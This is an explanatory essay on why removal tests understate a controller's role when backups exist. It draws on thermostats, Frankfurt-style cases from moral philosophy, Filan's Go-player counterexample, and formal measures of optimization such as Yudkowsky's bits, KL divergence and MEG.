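# Strong controllers that make little difference because their targets have backups

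## What it means for a capable controller to make no difference

A controller is a system that senses some quantity and acts to bring it to a target and keep it there, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a heated room. Important controllers usually have backups, which make it hard to measure what a controller does by the obvious method of removing it and seeing what changes. If something else would have kept the room warm, removing the thermostat changes almost nothing, and its measured effect is near zero however good it is.

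Suppose the room must be between 18 and 22 °C each morning. The standby, B, switches on only when the main controller, A, fails. The figures below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| What is in the room | Mornings in range | Per 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|
| No heating | 1 in 128 (about 0.8%) | 78 |
| One controller, A or B | 99% | 9,900 |
| Main controller A with standby B | 99.99% | 9,999 |

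Installing A in the unheated room raises the chance of a good morning by about 98 percentage points. Removing A from the pair lowers it by only about one point, because B alone achieves 99%. Over 10,000 nights, A adds 9,822 good mornings in the first comparison and 99 in the second. Yet A is the same device in both, with the same sensor and program, and it does the same heating on nearly every night.

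Both comparisons are removal tests, which compare what happens with a system present to what happens with it absent, disabled or scrambled. They differ in the baseline, the situation without the system, which is a cold room in the first comparison and a room that B heats in the second. The difference in outcome is the system's counterfactual impact. A's impact is 98 points against the first baseline and one point against the second, so it is defined only once we specify what else stays in the room.

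A controller's target is the set of outcomes it tends to bring about, whether or not anything inside it represents them. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a thermostat as a sensor, an actuator (the part that acts, here the heater) and a policy of correcting whatever the sensor shows to be off. An ordinary thermostat stores its set temperature, but Demski points out that such a system need not store its goal. A plant, for example, behaves like a very complicated thermostat, though no one part of it holds the goal. A backup is anything that would reach the same target if the controller under study failed or were absent. B is a backup by this definition, and a neighbour's radiators would be too if enough heat came through the wall.

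None of these terms describes A's capability, which is what A can do across a range of circumstances, such as a hard frost, an open window, or thirty people in the room. A's impact is what its presence changes in the circumstances that actually hold.

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) gives an example that shows how a controller's capability differs from its impact. A ball sits on the side of a valley, next to a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If nothing is in the way, the ball rolls down without help and the robot has no impact. If there is a barrier across the slope, the ball stops there unless the robot lifts it over. Flint considers the valley with the robot a more robust system than the valley without it, because the ball still reaches the bottom under many more kinds of disturbance. One has to vary the obstacles to learn the robot's capability, but can learn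 its impact by removing it while the obstacles stay fixed. Flint adds that the robot makes the system fragile in a new way, since a tiny change to its code could make it carry the ball uphill.

### Standbys, duplicates and late arrivals

The heated room has standby redundancy, in which B stays idle until A fails. A hospital's emergency generator works the same way, running only when the mains supply fails. The *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* includes in such systems a sensing and switching subsystem that detects the failure and brings in the idle unit. Because B can replace A only if A's failure is detected, a removal test on A is partly a test of that subsystem.

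In simultaneous redundancy, several systems act at once and each would suffice alone. Someone with an early flight sets two alarm clocks for five o'clock, and both ring. If either clock is removed, the sleeper still wakes at five, and the other clock does exactly what it would have done anyway. B, by contrast, is idle until A is removed and then starts working, which a meter on its heater would detect. An investigator can therefore tell the two structures apart by watching the parts as well as the outcome, even when the removal test gives the same near-zero figure for both.

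Engineers make almost the same distinction. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, distinguishes standby redundancy from active redundancy, in which all the units run together and the system compares or combines their outputs. Its active category is slightly broader than the two-clock case because it includes triple modular redundancy, where three identical modules compute the same thing and a circuit passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. The system can lose any one module and still work, but one module alone could not form a majority.

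Philosophers call the standby case preemption, because one cause acts before another that was ready to, and the simultaneous case overdetermination. *Prevention, Preemption, Sufficient Reason* (Hitchcock, 2007) treats them as separate problem cases for theories of causation. David Lewis developed the best-known theory that explains causation through what would have happened otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about preemption led him to propose a fairly radical revision of it.

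Sometimes no backup exists until the original is gone. For example, a small town's only bakery closes, and by the following summer a newcomer has opened another. This case falls outside the usual engineering idea of redundancy, which a glossary hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, defines as the provision of alternatives, any one of which can do the job whatever the state of the others. Nobody had provided the second bakery as an alternative, and it opened because the first had closed.

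Living things offer many parallels. Flint mentions a tree that sprouts a new trunk after being cut through at the base. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, observes that if any square mile of the earth's surface were destroyed, the biosphere would fill it back in, and that this would take longer if more were destroyed.

With replacements of this kind, the measured impact depends heavily on when it is measured. A week after the bakery closes, its impact looks large because the town has no bread. After a year, it may look like nothing. Such replacements also make it hard to use joint removal, the natural remedy for a misleading removal test, which means disabling a controller together with its backups to see what they secure between them. Joint removal is easy in the heated room, where unplugging A and B together cuts the share of good mornings from 99.99% to 0.8%, a loss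 of about 99 points. In the town, it would require keeping out all newcomers, because the replacement baker has not yet thought of moving there. That is a much bigger intervention than closing a shop, and it is likely to change other things as well.

### Why define optimization by removal

This matters for more than choosing a heater, because some writers have built a comparison like the removal test into the definition of optimization, which broadly means steering the world towards some outcomes rather than others. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail remarks that people tend to recognise optimization when they see it but struggle to say exactly what it is. The group wants an exact definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to optimize their environment strongly.

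Much of this work starts from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the process's preferences, then finds the share that are at least as good as the one that occurred. A tiny share means a great deal of optimization. In Yudkowsky's example, someone randomly shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion shuffles to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The resulting score, called optimization power and usually given in bits, measures how improbable an outcome at least this good would have been under some baseline.

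How much difference a controller makes depends on the baseline it is compared with. Demski considers the baseline fairly objective for a computer program that searches through a list of candidates, because one can compare the program's choice with a random draw from the list. It is much less clear what the unoptimized case would be for a controller, because it takes only one path through the world and the other paths exist only as counterfactuals.

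*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which it interprets as what we expect to happen if we do not act, or if we take some default action. If we apply this idea to devices instead of actions, the default for a thermostat is what we expect to happen in the room with the thermostat removed.

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan criticises a definition on which a system optimizes for a goal if and only if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had its parts scrambled at random. In a graded version, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan objects with counterexamples, including a Go player who has a stronger player waiting unseen behind him.

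The definition has several advantages. It requires no knowledge of a system's insides, which suits controllers because, by Demski's account, only their effectiveness matters. It also works for systems that have no stored goal, such as the plant. And it discounts whatever would have happened anyway. Because some systems drift towards better states by default, Altair proposes averaging the improvement over many starting conditions and counting only what a particular path achieves beyond that average. On a day without barriers, the robot in the valley gets no credit for the ball's descent, and most people would agree that it shouldn't. Finally, one can often carry out the removal, for example by recording the temperature with the device in place, then taking the device out and recording it again under the same conditions.

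When A is paired with B, however, A gets almost no credit under the definition. Without A the room would still be in range on 99% of mornings, so A optimizes the temperature by only about one point. B gets the same score, because removing it also lowers the success rate by about one point, although B sits idle on about 99 nights in 100 while A does the heating. The two scores add up to about two points, whereas removing both controllers would lower the rate by 99. Altair suggests locating an optimizer by changing parts of a system, running it again and seeing which changes spoil the result. Changing one controller at a time would reveal almost no optimization at either A or B. The room would then look like the biosphere, which Altair classes as a non-localized optimizer, even though a single identifiable device is doing the heating.

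For some purposes, the difference of about one percentage point is the right measure. A landlord deciding whether to repair A should care that the repair reduces bad mornings from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, regardless of how good a thermostat A is. But the figure doesn't show how well A controls temperature, or what would happen if A were moved to a house with no standby.

This result applies to Yudkowsky's formulation only with a qualification. His baseline is a world with no optimization process, so B is missing as well as A. Against that baseline a warm morning is a 1-in-128 event and the score is respectable, but it measures the outcome without separating A's share from B's. Getting a figure for A alone requires removing only A, and then B takes over. Flint would not try to divide the credit, because in his view the question of which part of an optimizing system does the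 optimizing has, in general, no answer.

How powerful a controller seems also depends on what the observer knows. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair treats optimization as surprising relative to some expectation, and accepts that the more one assumes about a system, the less surprising any optimized result will be. In his example, space probes land on a cloud-covered planet, roll away from their landing spots and gather in clusters. This is strange until one learns that the surface is full of craters. Knowing about B is like knowing about the craters. A long run of warm mornings is good evidence of A's power to an observer who has never heard of B, but one who knows about B would have expected the warm mornings with or without A.

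Filan's wording also joins two baselines, absence and random scrambling, which can give different results in a room with a standby. If A is absent, B takes over. A scrambled A might instead run its heater all night and take the room to 30 °C, while B stays idle because the switch responds only to a dead controller. Scrambling A could then lose nearly all of the 99 points, giving A almost all the credit instead of almost none. A's credit would depend on how the experimenter chose to break A and whether the switch could distinguish a broken controller from a working one.

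## Thought experiments against the removal test

Filan modelled his Go player on an older argument about moral responsibility. Most philosophers had long accepted that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

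The principle fits our ordinary excuses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch, and we stop blaming Kurt when we learn that a bully forced him to do it. Frankfurt noticed that in such cases, whatever makes the action unavoidable also brings it about. He therefore looked for a case in which something makes an action unavoidable without helping to produce it.

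In Frankfurt's first example, Jones has already decided to do something when another person threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. The threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts on his earlier decision. A critic can answer that Jones was still free to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If he sees that Jones is going to decide differently, he will use a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to rule out any other choice. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

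In later versions, Black usually uses a machine. In Fischer's (1999) *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Black implants a device that monitors Jones's brain while Jones is in the voting booth. Jones chooses Gore for his own reasons, and the device stays idle. If he had been about to choose Bush, the device would have stimulated his brain to produce a choice for Gore. Fischer calls this a fail-safe device, and engineers would call it standby redundancy.

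Frankfurt himself uses a removal test when he argues that Black played no part because everything happened just as it would have without him. The test gives the right answer for Black but the wrong one for Jones's own decision, because without that decision Black would have produced the same vote. The heated room has the same problem on any night when A works, since removing either controller would change almost nothing.

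### The Go player and the master

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go. He thinks about what would happen after various moves and plays the ones that make a win more likely. He is fairly good at it, and most people would agree that he is optimizing his moves to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan starts playing really bad moves, dies or vanishes, Shin will take over and play even better.

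Suppose the player wins 60 games in 100 against this opponent and Shin would win 95. Removing the player then raises his side's chances by 35 points. By the removal definition he is not optimizing to win, and in the graded version he scores minus 35, as if he were trying to lose. A still scored one point, because A and B together do slightly better than B alone, whereas the player keeps a stronger player from playing. Scrambling the player doesn't help him either, because Shin watches the moves and would replace a player who began to play at random, while B's switch responded only to a dead controller.

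A commenter on the post doubts that the example works. If the player's goal really is for his side to win, then he falls short by not letting Shin play, and the negative score is fair. He may still be optimizing strongly for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. The commenter acknowledges that one could describe any behaviour as strong optimization in this way, since every system is excellent at doing exactly what it does. To prevent this, the commenter proposes allowing only goals that are simple to state in some background language, such as the one humans use.

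The commenter also admits that it is a difficulty that the player may be mistaken about his situation. In the commenter's example, Alice has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we judged her by results, we would say that her goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this, we have to average over all the worlds she might be in, given her evidence. In most of them, the button creates paintings.

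The same averaging gives a more sensible score to the player who doesn't know about Shin. If a master is waiting behind the chair in one in a thousand of the games that look like this to the player, and an empty chair always loses, the player's average score is about 59.9 points instead of minus 35. But this average no longer measures what his presence changes in the game he is actually playing. It also requires someone to decide how probable the various worlds are. The commenter sees two options. We can use one set of probabilities for every agent, which will make agents with different expectations look silly, or we can try to extract each agent's own expectations, which nobody knows how to do in general. A thermostat has no expectations to extract, so only the first option is left for A, and its score would depend on how many rooms with thermostats we assume have standbys.

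The reply is weaker if the person behind the chair is exactly as good as the player. Both win 60 games in 100, so the player loses nothing by keeping his seat and there is no shortcoming to measure, yet the removal test still gives him zero. If the person behind him is a beginner who would win 20, the player gets plus 40. His score goes from minus 35 to zero to plus 40 as we change the person behind him, although his thinking and his moves stay the same.

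If we say the player's goal was to win by himself, he gets his 60 points back, since nobody else can bring that about. But we can choose a goal like this for any object. A scores very well at "the room is warm because of A", and a stone scores perfectly at "this stone is here". Allowing only simple goals rules these out, but it also returns us to "the room is warm", where A scores a single point. The commenter is right that a removal score means little until we specify the goal, but the player still fails the test on the most natural choice.

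### Bottle caps and bank balances

Filan had earlier criticized the same kind of definition with the opposite kind of counterexample, things that pass the test but do not optimize. One is a bottle cap, an example he got from Demski. A cap keeps water from evaporating or spilling. If we take it off or drill a hole in it, the bottle holds less water, so by the removal definition the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan thinks it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose.

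He concedes that a defender of the definition can rule out the cap by adding that an optimizer must be easier to describe as pursuing a goal than as a piece of matter. So he offers his liver, which is far more complicated. Without it he would be dead or too ill to work, and his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to think of anything the liver could do differently, with the rest of his body working as it does, that would make him much richer. By the removal test, the liver is therefore a very good optimizer of his bank balance, even though its actual function is to break down waste products and make proteins.

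In response, someone suggested that the test detects things *downstream* of an optimizer, since a person designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver. Filan replied that, if so, his liver would be downstream of an optimizer for his income, and natural selection would be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns.

We can distinguish these cases from A by changing the target quantity directly. If we open a window, A heats harder. If we take money out of Filan's account, his liver carries on as before, because it responds to what is in his blood. The cap doesn't respond to anything. The removal test can't detect this difference because it changes the system instead.

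Passing the removal test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for optimizing. The Go player optimizes but fails the test, while the liver passes it without optimizing anyone's bank balance. Insisting that "optimize" just means "raise" would save the definition by counting livers as optimizers of bank balances, but the word would then no longer pick out the systems that worry Filan. He wants to tell whether a program optimizes by looking at it before anyone runs it, so he wants a definition based on how the program works inside. He wrote in a later review that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

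### Guidance without alternatives

If Jones could not have voted for Bush, in what sense did he control his vote? John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered by distinguishing two kinds of control, which Fischer (1997) explains in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* using the example of a driving-school car.

A learner is driving a car with dual controls. She steers it to the right, and the instructor, who also wants to go right, does not intervene. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, he would have taken over and turned the car right himself. The learner has guidance control, because the car goes right as a result of her steering it in the normal way. She lacks regulative control, which is the power to make it go somewhere else. A driver in an ordinary car has both, so we seldom need to distinguish them. Fischer thinks that moral responsibility requires only guidance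 control.

In the heated room, A has guidance control of the temperature on every night that it works. It also has something like regulative control, because B is a more limited backup than the instructor and starts only when A fails, not when A is working at the wrong setting. If someone turns A's dial down to 12 °C, the room goes to 12 °C and B stays off. A therefore guides the temperature and could have guided it to a different level, yet removing A causes a loss of only one point, so the removal test measures neither kind of control.

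Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, start from the idea that guidance control requires the action to come from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism to be responsive to reasons. To test for this, we identify the mechanism that actually produced the action, imagine situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent has a good reason to act differently, and ask whether the agent would. Situations in which Black's device takes over don't count, because a different mechanism is then at work. The weakest version of the requirement is that the agent would act differently in at least one such situation, and the strongest is that the agent would do so whenever there is sufficient reason. Fischer's own version lies in between, adding to the weakest the condition that the agent must recognise reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern.

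A thermostat has no reasons, but the method still applies. We keep A's sensor, program and heater as they are, prevent B from starting, vary the frost and the windows, and see how often the room stays in range. This measures A's capability without any effect from B.

For results out in the world, such as a warm room, Fischer adds a rule about backups. He uses "triggering event" for an event that would start another route to the same result. When we ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, we must not add any triggering event that didn't actually happen. On a night when A works, B's switch stays open, and its closing would be a triggering event. If we remove A and hold the switch open, A gets back the 98 points it had in a room with no standby. Similarly, the Go player gets back his 60 if Shin may not sit down. Fischer's rule differs from joint removal, which disables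 B every night, including the one in a hundred when B heats the room and deserves the credit.

The rule doesn't help when two alarm clocks both ring at five, because each ringing actually happens and we may not assume it away. Fischer notes that he is dealing only with preemption. He also admits that he has no explicit theory of when two processes are of the same kind and relies on clear cases, though for a thermostat we can usually check the wiring diagram.

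*Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* discusses another objection, from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. If responsibility depends only on what actually happened, it is odd to base it on what the mechanism would have done in other situations. This is awkward for anyone who wants a single property to settle whether Jones is to blame. It is less so for thermostats, because we can ask what heated the room last night separately from how capable A is, such as how well it would cope with a hard frost.

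### Abilities that do not show

Philosophers ran into a similar problem when defining what makes a glass fragile. A fragile glass may never break, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes, nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. The obvious definition, that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck, fails in both directions, like the removal test. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* repeats a counterexample from David Lewis in which a sorcerer watches over the glass. If the glass is fragile, he makes it tough the instant before a blow lands, so it would not break. If it is tough, he makes it fragile as the blow arrives, so it would break although it was not fragile before. Like Shin, the sorcerer steps in as soon as someone carries out the test.

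A disposition can also stay intact while something else stops it from showing. A fragile glass in thick foam survives a fall, and philosophers say that the foam masks its fragility. Michael Fara extended this idea to abilities. On his account, as Pruss (2013) summarises it, a person is able to do something in given circumstances if and only if the person is disposed to do it when trying to in those circumstances. Black's device leaves Jones disposed to vote for Bush if he tries to, but ensures that we would never see him do it. If Fara is right, Jones could have done otherwise, and Frankfurt has not refuted the principle.

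The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a related distinction with Tim, a man stranded in the wilderness miles from any car. He can drive in the sense that he has the skill, but not in the sense that he has a car available. A controller's capability is like Tim's skill. On a freezing night with the windows open, A may run at full power while the room stays at 12 °C. Removing A would then not reduce the number of good mornings, even though nothing is wrong with A.

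The backup, B, hides something different, which is how much the room would depend on A if B were not there. A's ability to heat the room shows every night, while B's seldom does.

Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that accounts like Fara's share some of the problems of the older view, which explained abilities by what a person would do if they tried. Masking is also harder to invoke when the backup is part of the agent. In Fischer's example, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and dives in after a moment's thought. If he had considered walking on, overwhelming guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. It seems strange to say that Matthew's surroundings mask his ability to walk on when the obstacle is his own conscience. Engineers face the same question about where a system ends. If a manufacturer sells A and B in one casing as a single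 thermostat, removing the whole unit loses 99 points, whereas unplugging only A loses one.

### Which objections reach a thermostat

Philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt's argument works. Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do, have often welcomed it. But *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, though written by a compatibilist, argues that it is a bad argument and that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts out believing the principle. Other critics complain that the stories are too far from ordinary life to teach us much about blame. That complaint does not apply to backups for machines, because backups such as hospital emergency generators are part of ordinary life.

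Some defenders of the principle answer that Jones did have a small alternative. He could have shown a different pattern of brain activity, or he could have failed to vote for Gore *on his own*. Fischer calls such alternatives flickers of freedom and thinks they are too slight to make anyone responsible. He discusses Keith Wyma's story of learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran beside him, ready to catch him. Wyma thinks the ride was his own achievement because he could have wobbled enough to need catching. Fischer replies that it was his because of how he pedalled and balanced. The corresponding flicker in the heated room is that B could have heated it instead of A.

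An influential criticism concerns how Black knows when to act. He needs a sign of what Jones is about to decide, and Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Critics pose a dilemma. If the sign guarantees the decision, something has settled Jones's choice in advance, and philosophers who think free choices cannot have determining causes will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still have chosen differently after giving the sign, so he had an alternative.

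Defenders of Frankfurt have built more elaborate cases in response. In one by Derk Pereboom, Joe is about to cheat on his taxes, and he could decide against it only if a strong moral reason first occurred to him. A device will make him cheat if such a reason occurs. One could occur at any moment, but none does, and he cheats on his own. The device is triggered by something that must come before the opposite choice, so it doesn't require a sign that guarantees his actual choice. Critics have objected to this case too.

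The dilemma does not threaten the argument about controllers. A thermostat can control a room even if its behavior is fully determined, so B's switch can rely on a sign that guarantees A's failure, such as a dead power supply. B also doesn't need to predict that failure. Black has to act before Jones decides, but a room cools slowly enough for B to wait until A has stopped. An unreliable sign only makes B a worse backup. Suppose the switch detects only nine failures in ten and treats A's removal like any other failure. Removing A then lowers the share of good mornings from about 99.9% to about 89%, so A's impact rises from one point to nearly eleven, although A itself has not changed.

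The distinction between actions and their consequences matters for controllers. Jones may be responsible for voting as he did but not for Gore's having one more vote, since Gore would have had that vote whatever Jones decided. A controller's target is a consequence of this kind. "The room is between 18 and 22 °C in the morning" describes an outcome without mentioning A, and the removal test correctly shows that this outcome hardly depended on A.

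William Rowe describes a case in which someone seems responsible even for an inevitable consequence. You throw a railway switch and send a train down a track where it kills a dog. Unknown to you, Peter was standing by to throw the switch if you didn't. The dog would have died anyway, yet Rowe holds that you caused its death and are responsible for it. Responsibility aside, A similarly warmed the room last night, although B would have done so in its place. Explaining why that is true requires a theory of causation that can handle backups.

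## How formal measures of optimization score a controller with a backup

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure optimization, either as a number or as a yes-or-no verdict. According to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, no formal definition is generally accepted, and even a good one might be hard to apply to a real system. Most of the proposals compare what happened with a baseline, so a backup should lower A's score. The size of the drop varies widely, and under a few proposals the score does not drop at all.

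All the scores below for the heated room are new calculations, not published results. They use the same invented success rates as before (1 in 128 without heating, 99% with one controller, and 99.99% with both).

### Yudkowsky's measure

Yudkowsky defines optimization power as minus the base-2 logarithm of the chance that the baseline would have done at least as well, so each extra bit means that chance is half as large. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the chance of doing at least that well is 2 in 8, and the score is 2 bits.

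The room has only two outcomes, and a good morning is the better one, so we need only the baseline chance of a good morning:

- without heating, −log₂(1/128) = 7 bits
- with B in the room, −log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.0145 bits

A bad morning scores zero in both cases, because every outcome is at least as good as a bad one. If the nights are independent, their scores add up. If every morning for a year is good, A then scores a total of 5.3 bits beside B, which is less than it scores in a single night in the unheated room.

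Most of the 0.0145 bits would remain without A. B alone still produces a good morning on 99 nights in 100, and each of those nights also scores 0.0145 bits. The nightly average is about 0.01435 bits without A and 0.01450 with it, so A adds roughly 0.00014 bits.

Yudkowsky meant the score to be evidence of an optimizer as well as a way to credit one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he describes it as how surprised we should be by the outcome if we thought no optimizer was around, so a high score should make us suspect that there is one. A good morning is about 127 times as likely in a house with A as in an unheated house. But it is only 1.01 times as likely in a house with both controllers as in a house with B alone, so it is almost no evidence that A is there. A bad morning is much stronger evidence that A is missing, because it is 100 times as likely with B alone as with both.

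One commenter compares this use of the score to the misuse of p-values in statistics. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence against an optimizer, even though that outcome is very unlikely by chance. The objection is sound, but it makes little difference in the heated room, where A nearly always produces the best outcome available.

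Yudkowsky also noticed that people move the baseline without realising it. We give a computer program little credit for finding a solution that we could have found without apparent effort, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. He thinks this is one reason people say machines still aren't intelligent. Our own minds have the same role as B in such judgments.

A's low score beside B also depends on treating all temperatures between 18 and 22 °C as equally good. A backup can match a controller on a broad target like this and still do much worse on a narrower one. Suppose we rank mornings by how close the room is to 20 °C, and that A always gets within half a degree while B does so on one morning in 16. A then scores at least 4 bits beside B.

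### Measures that use expected utility

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* seeks a measure that also uses their utility, a number for how good each outcome is. The second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

One attempted formula calculates what share of the baseline's expected utility, above the utility of the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. (Expected utility is average utility, weighted by probability.) In the heated room this share is always 100%, because only good mornings are better than the worst outcome. A therefore scores zero bits even when there is no backup. The post rejects this formula for the related reason that the score depends too much on what the worst outcome is.

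The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, so a measure should give the same result whichever we choose. An older formula fails this test because it divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the baseline's expected utility. If a good morning is worth 1 and a bad one 0, A scores about 126 in the unheated room and 0.01 beside B. If a good morning is worth 0 and a bad one −1, A scores 0.99 in both rooms. The two scales represent the same preferences, but the backup reduces A's score only on the first.

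It also seems natural to require a score of zero when expected utility has not changed. Suppose B is a perfect backup, so the room does exactly as well with B alone as with both controllers. If the baseline includes B, adding A leaves expected utility unchanged, so A must score zero. The same is true for any measure that meets this requirement and any controller with a perfect backup in the baseline, however good the controller is.

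Three more requirements look just as reasonable. The score should change smoothly with the probabilities and utilities. A higher expected utility should always give a higher score. And if a coin toss decides between two results, the score should be the average of their scores. A measure that meets all these requirements must be expected utility, rescaled so that the baseline scores zero. In a room with two outcomes, the score is then the difference in success rates multiplied by a factor that depends on the baseline. If the factor is one, the score is 98 points in the unheated room and one point beside B, the same as in the removal test. This gives the removal test some support as a definition, since people who start from plausible requirements can arrive at it without intending to.

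The score depends greatly on the factor, though. If we divide A's gain by the largest gain still possible, the score is the share of the remaining bad mornings that A prevents. That share is 99% in both rooms, so an imperfect backup doesn't lower A's score. (Engineers make a similar comparison when they take ratios of failure probabilities.) If B never fails, however, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which violates the smoothness requirement. Dividing by the standard deviation of the baseline instead gives A a score of about 11.2 in the unheated room and 0.1 beside B.

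Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that drops the requirement about coin tosses. It is the size of the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would produce a result at least as good as the actual one. If A also played the radio all night, it would disturb the world more, but its score would not rise, because the room could have been just as warm without the music.

The size of a disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it from a baseline *p* to a new distribution *p′*, we take log₂(*p*/*p′*) for each outcome, weight it by the outcome's baseline probability, and add up the results. In the heated room, the smallest sufficient disturbance is one that just matches the success rate actually achieved:

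- without B, (1/128) × log₂((1/128)/0.99) + (127/128) × log₂((127/128)/0.01) ≈ −0.05 + 6.58 ≈ 6.5 bits
- with B, 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.0001) ≈ −0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.05 bits

Beside B, A scores higher on this measure than on Yudkowsky's because it makes bad mornings a hundred times rarer. But that improvement has a weight of only 0.01 in the formula, the baseline chance of a bad morning. To score a single bit beside B, A would have to reduce the pair's failures to about three in 10³³ nights. Garrabrant's idea also extends to negative scores, and the Go player with a master behind him scores about −0.8 bits.

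### Freezing a controller instead of removing it

Another proposal measures how much A reduces the effect of a disturbance. We make a tiny change to the actual world, such as letting in a little cold air, and work out its effect on the temperature in two cases. In the first, A responds as usual. In the second, A's output is exactly what it would have been without the change. If A is controlling the temperature, the effect will be smaller in the first case. The score is minus the logarithm of the ratio of the first effect to the second. The scores below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

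Things that don't respond to a disturbance score zero, because freezing them changes nothing. A bottle cap therefore scores zero for keeping water in the bottle, as does Filan's liver for his bank balance. We got the same result by changing the target quantity directly.

Suppose A is a proportional controller, so its heating increases in proportion to how far the room is below target. If its gain is 99, it supplies enough heat to offset 99 degrees of cooling for each degree the room is below target. If a steady draught would cool the room by *d* degrees, the actual drop *x* satisfies *x* = *d* − 99*x*, so *x* = *d*/100. A draught that would cool the room by 10 °C cools it by only 0.1 °C.

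When A works alone, freezing it lets the temperature drop by the full 10 °C, so its score is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. If an identical controller B works at the same time, the total gain is 198 and the drop is 10/199, or about 0.05 °C. Freezing A now raises the drop only to 0.1 °C, because B is still working. A therefore roughly halves the drop, and A and B each score ln 1.99 ≈ 0.69 nats. Their scores add up to about 1.4 nats, but freezing both controllers together gives ln 199 ≈ 5.3 nats.

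A standby has no such effect. B's switch responds only when A is dead, and a frozen A is still running its heater, so B stays off and A keeps all 4.6 nats, even if B would be a perfect replacement. Freezing A avoids the problem with scrambling it, where the result depended on whether the switch could recognise a broken controller. But the score measures only how A responds to tiny changes, not how it would cope with a hard frost.

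The measure can also score A too highly. In the proposal's own simulation, a room starts at 35 °C and a thermostat moves it towards 25 °C, correcting about 1% of the error at each step. The simulation repeats the run with a starting temperature a thousandth of a degree higher. The difference between the two runs dies away if the thermostat can respond, but remains if it is frozen. Doubling the thermostat's strength doubles the score, while adding huge regular swings in temperature leaves it unchanged.

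After 1,000 steps this thermostat's score is about 10.1 nats. If we add an identical thermostat that works at the same time, the first one's score rises slightly, to about 10.5, whereas it fell in the case of the draught. It rises because the disturbance happens once and then fades, and two thermostats make it fade about twice as fast as one. If the room starts a whole degree too warm, one thermostat leaves an error of about 0.00004 °C after 1,000 steps, while two leave about a billionth of a degree. That difference is too small for anyone to feel, but the score is logarithmic, so dividing the error by a given factor adds the same amount however small the error already is. A high score of this kind therefore shows that A is responding, but not that anyone needs the response.

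### Predicting a controller from its goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, based their measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

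To calculate it, we consider every policy the system might follow. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For each level of expected utility that some policy can reach, we find the most random policy that reaches it. The measure's name calls this randomness "entropy". Using the most random policy means we assume nothing about the system except its goal and competence. We then choose the one of these policies that best predicts what the system does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's actions, minus the same average for random guessing.

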